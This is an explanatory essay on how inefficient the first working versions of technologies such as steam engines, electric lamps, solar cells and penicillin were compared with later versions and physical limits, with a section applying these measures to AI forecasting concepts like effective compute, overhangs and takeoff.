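# How far from optimal the first working designs of a new technology are, and what that implies for AI

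## What "far from optimal" means and how it is measured

New technologies usually work badly at first. They arrive "in a very primitive condition", as the Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg put it in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, and most of their usefulness comes from a long series of later improvements. One of his examples is ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, which had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Thomas Watson Sr., then president of IBM, saw no large market for computers. Rosenberg argued that Watson may well have been right about computers like ENIAC, but that he didn't foresee how much smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable computers would become.

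People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can. If the first AGI is as crude for its kind as ENIAC was, a great deal of improvement lies ahead of it, and some of that might come quickly. Katja Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, measured how fast six areas of software had improved because she wanted to know how algorithms were likely to progress after AGI arrived.

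The steam engine is a good example of such a measurement. In 1712 the English inventor Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the vacuum. The engine turned 0.5% of its fuel's energy into useful work, according to Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*. A modern successor, the combined-cycle plant Keadby Unit 2 in Lincolnshire, uses the waste heat of a gas turbine to raise steam for a second turbine. Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* lists its efficiency as 64.18%, verified in May 2024. Keadby therefore delivers about 128 times as much useful output from the same amount of fuel energy.

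The factor of 128 is uncertain because descriptions of the early engines usually give the water raised but not the coal burned, so modern estimates rely on later records. *Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam* (Carr, 2011) uses figures that the engineer John Smeaton collected on fifteen Newcomen engines. On average, one bushel of coal raised 5.59 million pounds of water by one foot. A bushel weighed 84 pounds and held roughly 700 million foot-pounds of heat, which gives an efficiency of 0.8%. With that figure, Keadby is 80 times as efficient, so changing the estimate for the oldest machine reduces the gap by more than a third.

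Carr also found 0.8% for a pump of the type that Thomas Savery had patented in 1698, fourteen years before Newcomen's engine ran. A *first working design* is the earliest version that demonstrably does the job, however badly or expensively, so which of the two counts as first depends on the job. Savery's pump raised water for towns and manor houses but proved impractical in deep mines. It is therefore the first working design for raising water with fire, while Newcomen's engine is the first for draining a deep mine.

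### What to compare the first version with

An *efficiency gap* is the factor by which a first working design falls short of a stated comparison. The comparison needs to be stated because three are in common use, and they can give very different numbers for the same machine.

The most obvious way to measure how far a first design was from optimal is to compare it with the best later version, which proves that better performance is possible. But the best version keeps changing, so this comparison gives only a minimum for the gap. For example, a plant from the company Reverion has already broken Keadby's record, according to *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency*. When a technology is still young, even the best version so far may be far from optimal.

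A proved or physical limit does not change. No engine can deliver more energy than its fuel contains, and for some computing tasks mathematicians have proved that no method can use fewer than a certain number of steps. But engineers may never get near such a limit, so measuring against it can overstate how much improvement is achievable. They often use a lower, practical ceiling instead. Hartmut Spliethoff of the Technical University of Munich, quoted in the article on Reverion's plant, puts the accepted upper limit for thermal power plants at around 65%. Keadby's efficiency could rise by about 1% before reaching that ceiling, compared with 56% before reaching the 100% that conservation of energy allows. Spliethoff's figure is a judgement about one class of machine, and a different class may exceed it.

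The remaining comparison is with a biological counterpart, such as a bird for an aircraft or a brain for an AI system. An animal proves that the job can be done with a given amount of energy, material or experience, even if no engineer knows how, but better designs may be possible. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the human brain as a benchmark for AI training but argues that software could go well beyond it, partly because brains have to satisfy biological constraints and partly because people spend so little of their lives in focused study. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* argues that evolution tends to produce intricate, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would serve human purposes almost as well, so a machine can be far less efficient than the animal and still do the job.

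In a hypothetical example, a device's first version was 0.5% efficient, the best version today is 40% efficient, and the physical limit is 60%.

| From | To | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version (0.5%) | Best now (40%) | 80 | 1.9 |
| Best now (40%) | Limit (60%) | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| First version (0.5%) | Limit (60%) | 120 | 2.1 |

Two people who agree on every fact may still describe the first version as "80 times" and "120 times worse than it could have been", because one compares it with the best version so far and the other with the best possible version. For questions about the future, the relevant figure is the remaining 1.5-fold improvement between those two versions.

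The table gives ratios because differences in percentage points mislead. Raising efficiency from 0.5% to 1% halves the fuel needed, while raising it from 40% to 40.5%, also half a point, saves only about 1.2%. Ratios also have no units, so we can compare a steam engine with a sorting algorithm. Improvements usually multiply, so eleven successive improvements of 50% each would more than cover the 80-fold gap. Counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, turns this multiplication into addition, as in the last column. The hypothetical device has come two thirds of the way to its limit in percentage points, but more than nine tenths of the way in orders of magnitude.

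### The choice of measure

Energy efficiency cannot exceed 100%, so a device's starting efficiency limits how much it can improve. A device that starts at 0.5% can improve at most 200-fold, and one that starts at 30% can improve at most about 3.3-fold.

Cost, speed and brightness have no limit so close by. Solar panels fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt over four decades, a factor of about 280, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*. The article also gives this as a decline of 99.6%, which makes the remaining room for improvement look small, even though a further tenfold fall would only move the figure to 99.96%. We can learn little about which technology started out worse by comparing an 80-fold gain in engine efficiency with a 280-fold fall in solar panel prices, because only efficiency has a nearby limit. Most measures of AI progress are like cost and speed in this respect. They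 presumably have limits, but these are much harder to locate than the limit that the energy content of coal sets on an engine.

What counts as an improvement also depends on the measure. The early Newcomen engines were no more fuel-efficient than Savery's pump, but they were far more reliable and could pump from much greater depths, and about a hundred were built within twenty years. Decades later, James Watt's engine kept the main cylinder hot by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. Carr calculates an efficiency of 4.7% for one that Watt described in 1792. The metal mines of Cornwall, which had to bring in coal from far away, bought Watt's engines readily. Coal mines kept their Newcomen engines long afterwards, even though these were several times less efficient, because they ran on waste coal that was worth almost nothing.

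### Gap, speed and jump

Three separate quantities are easy to confuse: how far the first version is from optimal, how fast that gap closes, and how much the first version improves on the older technology it replaces. A terrible first version does not imply that progress afterwards was fast, or that the invention changed everything overnight.

The jump can even be negative. Rick Korzekwa notes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that the first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. At the other extreme is a *discontinuity*, a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts measures a jump by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. The group excludes cases in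 which a quantity merely goes from zero to something, because such a jump can be infinite but unimportant, as when a new brand makes its first scooter.

Bright light sources show how much the three quantities can differ. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* follows the most intense artificial light from the burning glasses of antiquity to modern lasers. In 1943, scientists on the Manhattan Project made the argon flash by surrounding high explosive with argon gas, so that they could photograph implosions. It equalled roughly 1,000 years of earlier progress in one step, partly because earlier progress was so slow. AI Impacts estimates that intensity grew by an average of 0.4% a year before 1943, and at that rate doubling takes over 170 years. Light sources of that kind hardly improved in the next sixty years, so the gap between the first argon flash and later versions was small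 despite the enormous jump.

The laser arrived in 1960 without a substantial jump over existing light sources, but the best lasers now produce light 16 orders of magnitude more intense than an argon flash. AI Impacts gives an average doubling time for intensity of four months over the first fifteen years, while Korzekwa, who collected the data, elsewhere gives six. That two-month difference has a large effect on the total improvement, because fifteen years contains 45 doublings at the faster rate and 30 at the slower one, and the resulting totals differ by a factor of more than 30,000. Steam power improved much more slowly, taking three centuries to get from Newcomen's engine to the Keadby power station.

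### The same ideas applied to AI

An AI model gains its abilities during training, when a program adjusts the model's internal numbers using many examples. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Two models with the same training compute can differ widely in ability if one had a better network design, better data or a better training method.

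Forecasters handle this by multiplying physical compute by software efficiency to get *effective compute*. In an illustration from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that published a long model of AI takeoff, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^26 in 2020 terms. The multiplier for a single improvement is called the compute-equivalent gain. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a gain of 2 means that half the compute gives the same performance. Using one multiplier for every training run assumes that a method helps small and large runs equally. Epoch AI concedes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is a simplification.

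The efficiency gap of a first AGI would be the training compute it used, divided by the training compute that better software would need for the same ability. The same ratio could be calculated for *running* the finished system, and it might differ from the ratio for training. AI Impacts suggests that training a system usually takes far more computation than running it, so whoever has enough compute to train the first AGI may also be able to run a great many copies.

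A *hardware overhang* exists when the world already has more computing power than a newly found AI method needs. In that case, AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* explains, there are probably many powerful systems as soon as there is one, because people can run it on existing machines. Without an overhang, the software arrives before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful systems are expensive and stay rare. A *software overhang* exists when large software gains are still unexploited when an AI ability first appears, so the ability could improve quickly on existing hardware. It is the part of the efficiency gap at the time of invention that people or AI systems could close reasonably soon.

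One kind of overhang can turn into the other. If the first AGI occupies every suitable chip in the world, there is no hardware overhang. If somebody then finds software that does the same work with a hundredth of the computation, those chips can run a hundred copies. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, combines the two in its definition, in which new algorithms exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. One proposal in *Taboo compute overhang*, a discussion on the same forum, was to reserve the word for how much developers could quickly enlarge their biggest training runs, which depends on budgets and chip supply and hardly at all on how good the software is.

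*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. People disagree about when it starts. A participant in that discussion recalled that the philosopher Nick Bostrom originally treated takeoff speed as a question about what happens after AGI. In the AI researcher Paul Christiano's account, takeoff is already under way before AGI. Some forecasting models start even earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two that forecast the gap in effective compute between AI that can automate 20% of tasks and AI that can automate all of them. Such models need both the size of the gap and the speed at which it is crossed, and the history of first working designs bears on each separately.

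The size of the gap matters most directly for a *software intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software on a fixed stock of hardware. The loop would run out of possible improvements almost at once if the first AGI's software were within a factor of two of the best possible, but it could produce very large gains if that software were a million times worse than the best possible. The gap also affects who gets the technology. Epoch AI points out that large, easily copied software gains would let a second developer catch up soon after the first, and with less hardware. The size of the gap does not determine how fast the gains would come. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes two opposing effects on their speed: better AI systems do more and better research, but each further improvement is harder to find because researchers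 have already made the easy ones.

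## Machines and industrial processes measured against physical limits

The two efficiency estimates for early Newcomen engines, 0.5% and 0.8%, may both be right, because they probably describe engines of different dates. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), the earliest engines burned 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, small improvements by their operators cut this to 30, and John Smeaton's redesign of about 1770 cut it to 17.6. With the heating value that Carr assumes for British coal, these figures correspond to efficiencies of 0.5%, 0.8% and 1.3%. Smeaton surveyed the engines in 1769, so their efficiency had probably risen by half before anybody measured it systematically. Other technologies may also have started out worse than their earliest good records suggest.

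### Steam engines

Engineers at the time measured an engine's *duty*, the number of pounds of water it raised by one foot per bushel of coal. In Smeaton's survey, the best engine had a duty of 7.44 million and the worst 3.22 million, a 2.3-fold difference between engines of the same basic design. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) describes how Smeaton then built an experimental engine at his house and varied one component at a time. By 1772 he had achieved a duty of 9.45 million. He also designed a better mill for boring cylinders, which reduced friction and heat loss.

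James Watt found a flaw that this kind of tuning could not fix. Keeping the cylinder hot saved fuel, but some of the injected water then boiled in the vacuum, and the new steam reduced the engine's power. His separate condenser of 1765 avoided this problem. The first full-scale engines followed only in 1776, because they needed much more accurate valves and cylinders. John Wilkinson's boring mill of 1774 supplied the cylinders. Watt's pumping engines reached a duty of 18 million at first and later 26 million.

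Individual engines did better. Carr gives an efficiency of 4.7% for one at Wheal Butson, a Cornish mine, that Watt described in 1792. That figure is probably a little high, because Carr uses 84 pounds as the weight of a bushel of coal, while Nuvolari notes that a bushel of the Welsh coal used in Cornwall weighed 94 pounds. Using the heavier bushel lowers the efficiency to 4.2%.

In 1798 Watt inspected an engine at Herland in Cornwall with a duty of 27 million, pronounced it perfect and said nobody should expect further improvement. The engine used steam at atmospheric pressure. Watt opposed high pressure because he feared boiler explosions, and until 1800 his firm's patent blocked most rival designs. In 1812 Richard Trevithick built an engine that let in high-pressure steam for a small part of the stroke, then closed the valve and let the expanding steam push the piston the rest of the way.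 He did not patent it, so others could copy it freely.

In 1811 the Cornish mine managers also began publishing a monthly report, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, that listed each engine's design and duty. Average duty rose from 19.3 million in 1812 to 48.7 million in 1838. The best engine of 1835 averaged 91.7 million, an efficiency of almost 12%. Another engine reached 125 million in a 24-hour trial that year, but Street Guide's *Austen's 80-inch pumping engine house on Fowey Consols* notes that people fiercely disputed the result. Some of the gain came from better maintenance and operation. A Boulton and Watt engine at Stray Park doubled its duty within three years of entering the reports.

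The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the theoretical limit on the efficiency of heat engines in 1824. An engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and rejects it at T₀ can turn at most (T₁ − T₀)/T₁ of that heat into work. Newcomen's engine used steam at about 100°C (373 kelvin). If the steam condensed at 30°C (303 kelvin), the limit was 19%, and the engine achieved 0.5%. With steam at 600°C and the same condensing temperature, the limit is 65%.

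Pingshan Phase II, a coal plant in China's Anhui province, uses steam of about that temperature and reached 49.37% efficiency in a December 2022 test, according to Power Magazine's *China's Pingshan Phase II Sets New Bar*. That is about 99 times the efficiency of the earliest Newcomen engines. Hotter steam raised the Carnot limit by a factor of 3.5. The remaining factor of 28 came from getting closer to that limit, from less than 3% of it in the first engines to 76% at Pingshan.

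Recent gains have been small. The record was 47.5% in January 2016, according to GE's *Supercritical Thinking* (2016). Pingshan's engineers beat it without new materials, partly by mounting some of the turbines 82 metres above the ground, next to the boiler outlets, to shorten the hot steam pipes. A plant at Yuncheng in Shandong, which opened in June 2026, runs at 630°C. It relies on G115, a new steel that was difficult to weld, according to CGTN's *World's first 630℃ thermal power unit passes test in China* (2026).

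Sxcoal's *China says 96% of coal power capacity meets ultra-low emission standards* (2026) describes Yuncheng as the first coal plant to pass 50% efficiency, with a design figure of 50.05%. That figure excludes the electricity the plant itself uses. Sxcoal also gives the coal burned per kilowatt-hour supplied as 256.28 grams, which is an efficiency of about 48%, and by that measure Pingshan is still ahead. Plants like Keadby are more efficient than either because their gas turbines take in heat at far higher temperatures than any steam boiler.

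### Electric lamps

Thomas Edison's first successful lamp, made in October 1879, contained a carbonised sewing thread in a vacuum. It burned for 40 hours before Edison destroyed it by raising the voltage. Scientists who tested a replica in 1929 measured 1.4 lumens per watt, according to Anderson and Saby's *The electric lamp*. A lumen is a unit of visible light, weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each colour. A candle gives 0.2 to 0.3 lumens per watt. The economist William Nordhaus put an 1883 bulb at 2.6, a figure repeated in HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, so electric lamps may have nearly doubled in efficiency within four years.

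A hot filament radiates mostly invisible infrared, and the visible share grows as the filament gets hotter. Carbon filaments could run at only about 1,700°C, because above that they evaporated too quickly. By 1900 Edison believed that the carbon lamp could improve no further. He was nearly right about carbon, and the later gains came from metals. Osmium gave 5.5 lumens per watt in 1898, and tantalum gave 7 a few years later. Tungsten, which melts at 3,380°C, started at 7.8 and displaced every other filament within about ten years.

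Tungsten was brittle, and most people thought it always would be, until William Coolidge found a way to draw it into wire for filaments. Irving Langmuir then filled the bulb with an inert gas to slow the tungsten's evaporation, a step the US Department of Energy dates to 1913. By 1979 an ordinary bulb gave 17.4 lumens per watt, about 12 times as much as Edison's first lamp, but still turned only 7% of its power into visible light.

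Fluorescent lamps, introduced in 1938, produce light without a white-hot solid. An electric current makes mercury vapour emit ultraviolet light, which a coating on the glass converts to visible light. By 1979 fluorescent lamps gave 80 lumens per watt. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) produce light directly in a semiconductor. The first white ones, in 1996, gave roughly 5 lumens per watt, less than an ordinary bulb. In 2021 the manufacturer Signify launched a household LED bulb that gives 210 lumens per watt, 150 times as much as Edison's lamp.

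The theoretical limit on a lamp's efficiency depends on what colour of light the user will accept. A watt of pure green light, at the wavelength the eye is most sensitive to, contains 683 lumens. Low-pressure sodium lamps had reached 183 lumens per watt by 1979, but their light is almost entirely yellow. White light can contain at most about 250 to 370 lumens per watt, depending on how accurately it has to show colours. The best possible white lamp would therefore be about 260 times as efficient as Edison's, and the best possible green lamp nearly 490 times as efficient.

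### Solar cells and aluminium smelting

In 1954 Daryl Chapin, Calvin Fuller and Gerald Pearson of Bell Labs made a silicon solar cell that turned about 6% of sunlight into electricity. Hoffman Electronics reached 14% by 1960, helped by a grid of fine metal contacts that lowered the cell's resistance. Later groups textured the cell's surface to reflect less light and added thin layers that stop charge carriers from being lost at the surface. The University of New South Wales passed 20% in the 1980s and reached about 25% in the 1990s. In 2025 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi reported 27.8% for a cell with all its contacts on the back, where they cast no shadow.

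Silicon can't absorb photons below a certain energy, and it wastes the surplus energy of the others as heat. William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated in 1961 that such losses limit a cell made of one material to roughly 30% efficiency, and the modern figure for silicon is 29.4%. The Bell Labs cell was within a factor of five of the silicon limit. Stacking different materials raises the limit to about 68% in ordinary sunlight, the most any solar cell could reach and about 11 times the Bell Labs cell's efficiency. The gap also depends on which cell counts as the first, since Charles Fritts had made selenium cells in 1883 that were at most about 1% efficient.

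Aluminium smelting started almost as close to its limit. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found that they could dissolve aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, and separate out the metal with an electric current. Each kilogram needs at least 2,980 ampere-hours of charge, so the energy used, in kilowatt-hours per kilogram, is

energy = 2.98 × cell voltage ÷ current efficiency,

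where current efficiency is the share of the charge that ends up producing metal. A modern cell at 4 volts and 95% needs about 12.5. The earliest commercial smelters needed roughly 40 to 50, and American smelters still averaged around 26 just after the Second World War. Larger cells, automatic feeding of the oxide and conductors arranged to cancel out magnetic disturbances accounted for much of the later progress. Norsk Hydro designed its pilot line at Karmøy in Norway, which opened in 2018, to use 12.3.

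Smelting aluminum takes a minimum of about 6 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, including the energy to heat the ingredients. Smelters have trouble getting near this minimum partly because no affordable wall material survives direct contact with the molten cryolite, so they let the cell lose enough heat for a frozen crust to form and protect the walls.

### Penicillin

When Howard Florey's group at Oxford grew *Penicillium* mould for the first treatments in 1940 and 1941, each millilitre of broth contained about 2 units of penicillin, or little more than a millionth of a gram. In 1941 a US government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, began feeding the mould corn steep liquor, a waste product of starch making, and yields rose about tenfold. Manufacturers also moved from shallow dishes to deep, aerated tanks. In 1943 the Peoria laboratory found a better strain on a mouldy cantaloupe. Researchers exposed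 its descendants to X-rays and ultraviolet light and kept the most productive mutants, which by about 1945 gave 500 to 900 units per millilitre.

Companies have continued with mutation and selection ever since, and modern fermentations reach around 50 grams per litre, or about 80,000 units per millilitre, some 40,000 times the Oxford figure. The highest possible concentration is unknown. Biochemists can calculate the maximum yield from sugar, which is at most about half a molecule of penicillin per molecule of glucose, but this doesn't determine how concentrated the broth can become. Industrial strains are well short of that maximum yield.

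### Comparing the gaps

The last column of the table gives the time taken to close half the gap, on a logarithmic scale, between the first version and the best. For steam, the halfway point is an efficiency of about 5%, which is ten times the first engine's and a tenth of Pingshan's. The best Cornish engine reached it in 1817. The aluminium and penicillin figures are approximate.

| Technology | First version | Best version | Limit | First to best | First to limit | Years to close half the gap to the best |
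|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power (efficiency) | 0.5% (1712) | 49.4% (2022) | 65%, for steam at 600°C | 99 | 130 | 105 |
| Electric lamps (lumens per watt) | 1.4 (1879) | 210 (2021) | 370, for white light | 150 | 260 | 59 |
| Silicon solar cells (efficiency) | 6% (1954) | 27.8% (2025) | 29.4% | 4.6 | 4.9 | 6 |
| Aluminium smelting (kWh per kg) | 40–50 (about 1890) | 12.3 (2018) | about 6 | 3–4 | 7–8 | about 65 |
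| Penicillin (units per ml) | 2 (1941) | about 80,000 (today) | unknown | about 40,000 | unknown | about 4 |

The choice of measure explains some of the spread, since penicillin concentration has no nearby limit as efficiency does. But steam engines and solar cells are both measured by energy efficiency, and the first steam engines were a factor of 130 below their limit, while the first solar cells were a factor of five below theirs.

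The ordering better matches how well people understood the science at the start. The Bell Labs team had a working theory of semiconductors, and Hall and Héroult could rely on Michael Faraday's laws of electrolysis, which were half a century old. Newcomen had no theory of heat. Edison started before physicists had worked out how the spectrum of a hot object depends on its temperature, and Howell and Schroeder (1927) recall in *History of the Incandescent Lamp* that lamps were "still more or less of a mystery" when his factory opened in 1880. The Oxford group didn't know the structure of penicillin or how the mould made it.

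Good theory mattered less for closing the gap afterwards. Steam engines had passed their halfway point before Carnot published anything, and practising engineers then ignored him for decades. Cornish engineers thought steam did its work through pressure alone, as water does in a water wheel, yet they still raised average duty by a factor of two and a half. Penicillin producers multiplied their yields by picking the best mutants without knowing which genes had changed.

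A lack of materials and tools also held back several first designs. Denis Papin, who built a small piston device in 1690, couldn't find a workshop able to make large cylinders easily. Newcomen's engine worked at atmospheric pressure, which suited the boilers and workshops of 1712 but also kept its Carnot limit at 19%. Edison's factory had to make its own electrical instruments, and its only machinery, apart from some blowers, was a screw pump that raised mercury for the vacuum process.

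An invention that is delayed until its last missing part is available may start closer to its limit. Chemists produced aluminium with electric batteries in 1854, but battery power was far too expensive for industry. Practical dynamos existed by 1886, so the first commercial smelters began with a mature power source. The Bell Labs cell likewise used silicon that the electronics industry had already learned to purify. With only five cases, though, it's hard to separate this explanation from scientific understanding, since the two technologies with the smallest gaps had both advantages.

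Neither explanation accounts for how quickly the gaps closed. Penicillin had the largest gap, yet half of it closed fastest, while aluminium had one of the smallest and took about 65 years to get halfway. The time and money needed for each experiment seem more relevant. A laboratory could test thousands of mutant moulds in a season, but testing a new smelting cell or mine engine meant building one. Nuvolari finds that Cornish duty rose fastest while the mines were expanding and installing new engines, and that it declined and then stagnated when mining contracted after the 1850s.

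### What hand-picked cases leave out

All five technologies succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate how often a poor first version leads to large improvements. A list of today's best technologies would leave out Savery's steam pump and D. McFarlane Moore's lamps. William Blakey tried to cut the pump's fuel consumption in the 1760s, with little success, and the one that Smeaton tested in 1774 was still only 0.8% efficient, 76 years after the patent. Moore's lamps, introduced in 1895, used gas-filled glass tubes up to 60 metres long and more than 10,000 volts, and were going out of use by 1912.

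Long records also tend to exist for quantities that people were trying to improve. Cornish mines, where coal was expensive, published their engines' duty, while collieries had much less reason to record or improve it.

The measured improvement also depends on where one technology ends and another begins. An LED does the same job as Edison's lamp but shares almost none of its design. Filament bulbs for general use improved about 12-fold in their first hundred years, and the rest of the 150-fold gain came from later inventions. One could make first designs look close to their limits by choosing filament bulbs, solar cells and aluminium, or far from them by choosing steam, electric lighting and penicillin.

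## Surveys across many technologies: poor first versions, jumps and cost curves

Five hand-picked technologies can't show what is typical, but several researchers have looked for patterns across dozens. In 2022 Korzekwa reviewed the technologies that AI Impacts had studied and concluded that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, of 1858, took a day to send a message about as long as two tweets. It stopped working for long periods and failed completely after three weeks. The first laser, which Theodore Maiman built in 1960, didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber on the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. They took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland.

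Korzekwa's explanation is that people racing towards a milestone improve only what the milestone requires. A bomber that has to cross an ocean needs range, which its designers can get more easily by giving up the ability to carry bombs. A team that insists on a practical aircraft has a harder problem and will probably lose the race. Maiman's competitors were working on lasers that had clearer practical uses but were much harder to get right. Builders also learn from the crude version how to make the practical one.

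Another reason may be that builders often don't understand what they are building. Korzekwa found that experts usually disagreed about which methods would work until one did. The telegraph team disagreed about how signals travel along very long cables, and this disagreement eventually led to the cable's failure. Few of the researchers trying to build a laser expected Maiman's design to succeed.

Progress then tends to speed up. Sailing ships took roughly 300 years to double their speed across the Atlantic, steamships took about 50, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. In telecommunications, the product of bandwidth and distance doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. Surgeons successfully used a laser on an eye within 18 months of Maiman's first laser. Korzekwa suggests that a first version leaves many easy improvements to make, and that engineers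 find them sooner once the technology is in use. Computer hardware is a counterexample, because its progress stayed smooth even when the underlying technology changed.

Korzekwa also noticed that progress had often been accelerating before a famous invention. Steamships cut the time for an Atlantic crossing by a factor of four over the roughly hundred years that included the first cable and the first flight. This pattern may only reflect that most technologies were improving faster and faster between 1700 and 2000.

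These patterns are impressions that Korzekwa didn't test statistically. People had suggested most of the technologies to AI Impacts as possible sudden jumps, and AI Impacts favoured those with a clear measure of progress. Korzekwa thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong.

### Nuclear weapons

The clearest exception that Korzekwa knows of is the first nuclear weapon, which was useful at once. Manhattan Project scientists had to produce a working weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so they solved many practical problems before they tested anything. The device they exploded in New Mexico in July 1945 had the same basic design as the bomb that struck Nagasaki 24 days later. Korzekwa argues that without those constraints, it would probably have been easier to start with a test device that was useless as a weapon.

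Physics also made a weak first nuclear weapon unlikely. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Even a clumsily designed device is likely to produce a very large explosion once it passes that threshold. But it could still have been too heavy for any aircraft to carry, and avoiding that took a great deal of engineering. The whole project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

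The first bombs were nevertheless far from the best possible. By 1960, some weapons released 1,000 times as much energy for their mass, whereas conventional explosives had improved by only 20% in the century before 1945. A first working design can therefore be good enough to use in a war and still be 1,000 times less efficient than designs from 15 years later.

### Jumps measured in years of past progress

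Nuclear weapons were also an enormous jump over what came before. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measured many such jumps in years of past progress. For example, suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years' worth of progress, in five years, which puts it 95 years ahead of the trend.

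For a trend that grows exponentially, the calculation uses doublings. By Grace's figures, explosives went from about half to about twice the power of TNT, weight for weight, over roughly a thousand years, which is two doublings. One of the first nuclear bombs was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is another eleven doublings. At 500 years each, those eleven would have taken 5,500 years. AI Impacts estimates about 7,000 from its fuller data.

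The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. It called a jump *large* if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and *robust* if the new point, judged by eye, lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten jumps met both criteria.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
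| *Great Eastern*, a steamship | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
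| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Alcock and Brown's flight is on the list even though it barely succeeded. They crossed the Atlantic in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Aircraft had been getting faster since the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, but none of those gains counted towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until an aircraft could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Their flight therefore added sixteen years of steady improvement to the record all at once. Grace estimates that if the Wrights' 30-mile-an-hour machine had been able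 to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

Ballistic missiles caused a jump in transatlantic speed for a similar reason. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can't cross the Atlantic unless it travels at roughly 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' data for that route flew at 288 knots. Anyone who compared the trends for rockets and aircraft could have predicted this jump.

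The *Great Eastern* had more to do with the ambition of its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, than with a new technology. It was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years before selling it, and it then laid the telegraph cable of 1866. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The size of the jump depends heavily on the assumed trend. It represents about 400 years of progress if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years if their growth was hyperbolic, which fits the data for British warships better.

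A jump can also depend on the task. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words, while a fast ship took about nine days to carry a letter of any length. The cable was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend for short messages, but the ship was quicker for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

This may be why AI Impacts found most of its jumps in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind had an average of two large jumps each, including jumps that were not robust. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and none had a large jump. Neither did the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition. The sample is small, but large jumps seem to be rarer in the things people care about most.

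Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a sign that fast progress will continue.

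### How common large jumps are

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of its 38 trends (32%). That share is too high for technologies in general, because the researchers asked people for examples of jumps, looked into the promising ones and then chose measures on which a jump seemed likely. AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound. They could be too low in one respect, since the group followed some trends for only part of their history.

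The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Sempere read briefly about each one and judged that 19 had shown a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) seemed to have had a big jump, and Sempere guessed that about a third of those, or four technologies (8%), would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests.

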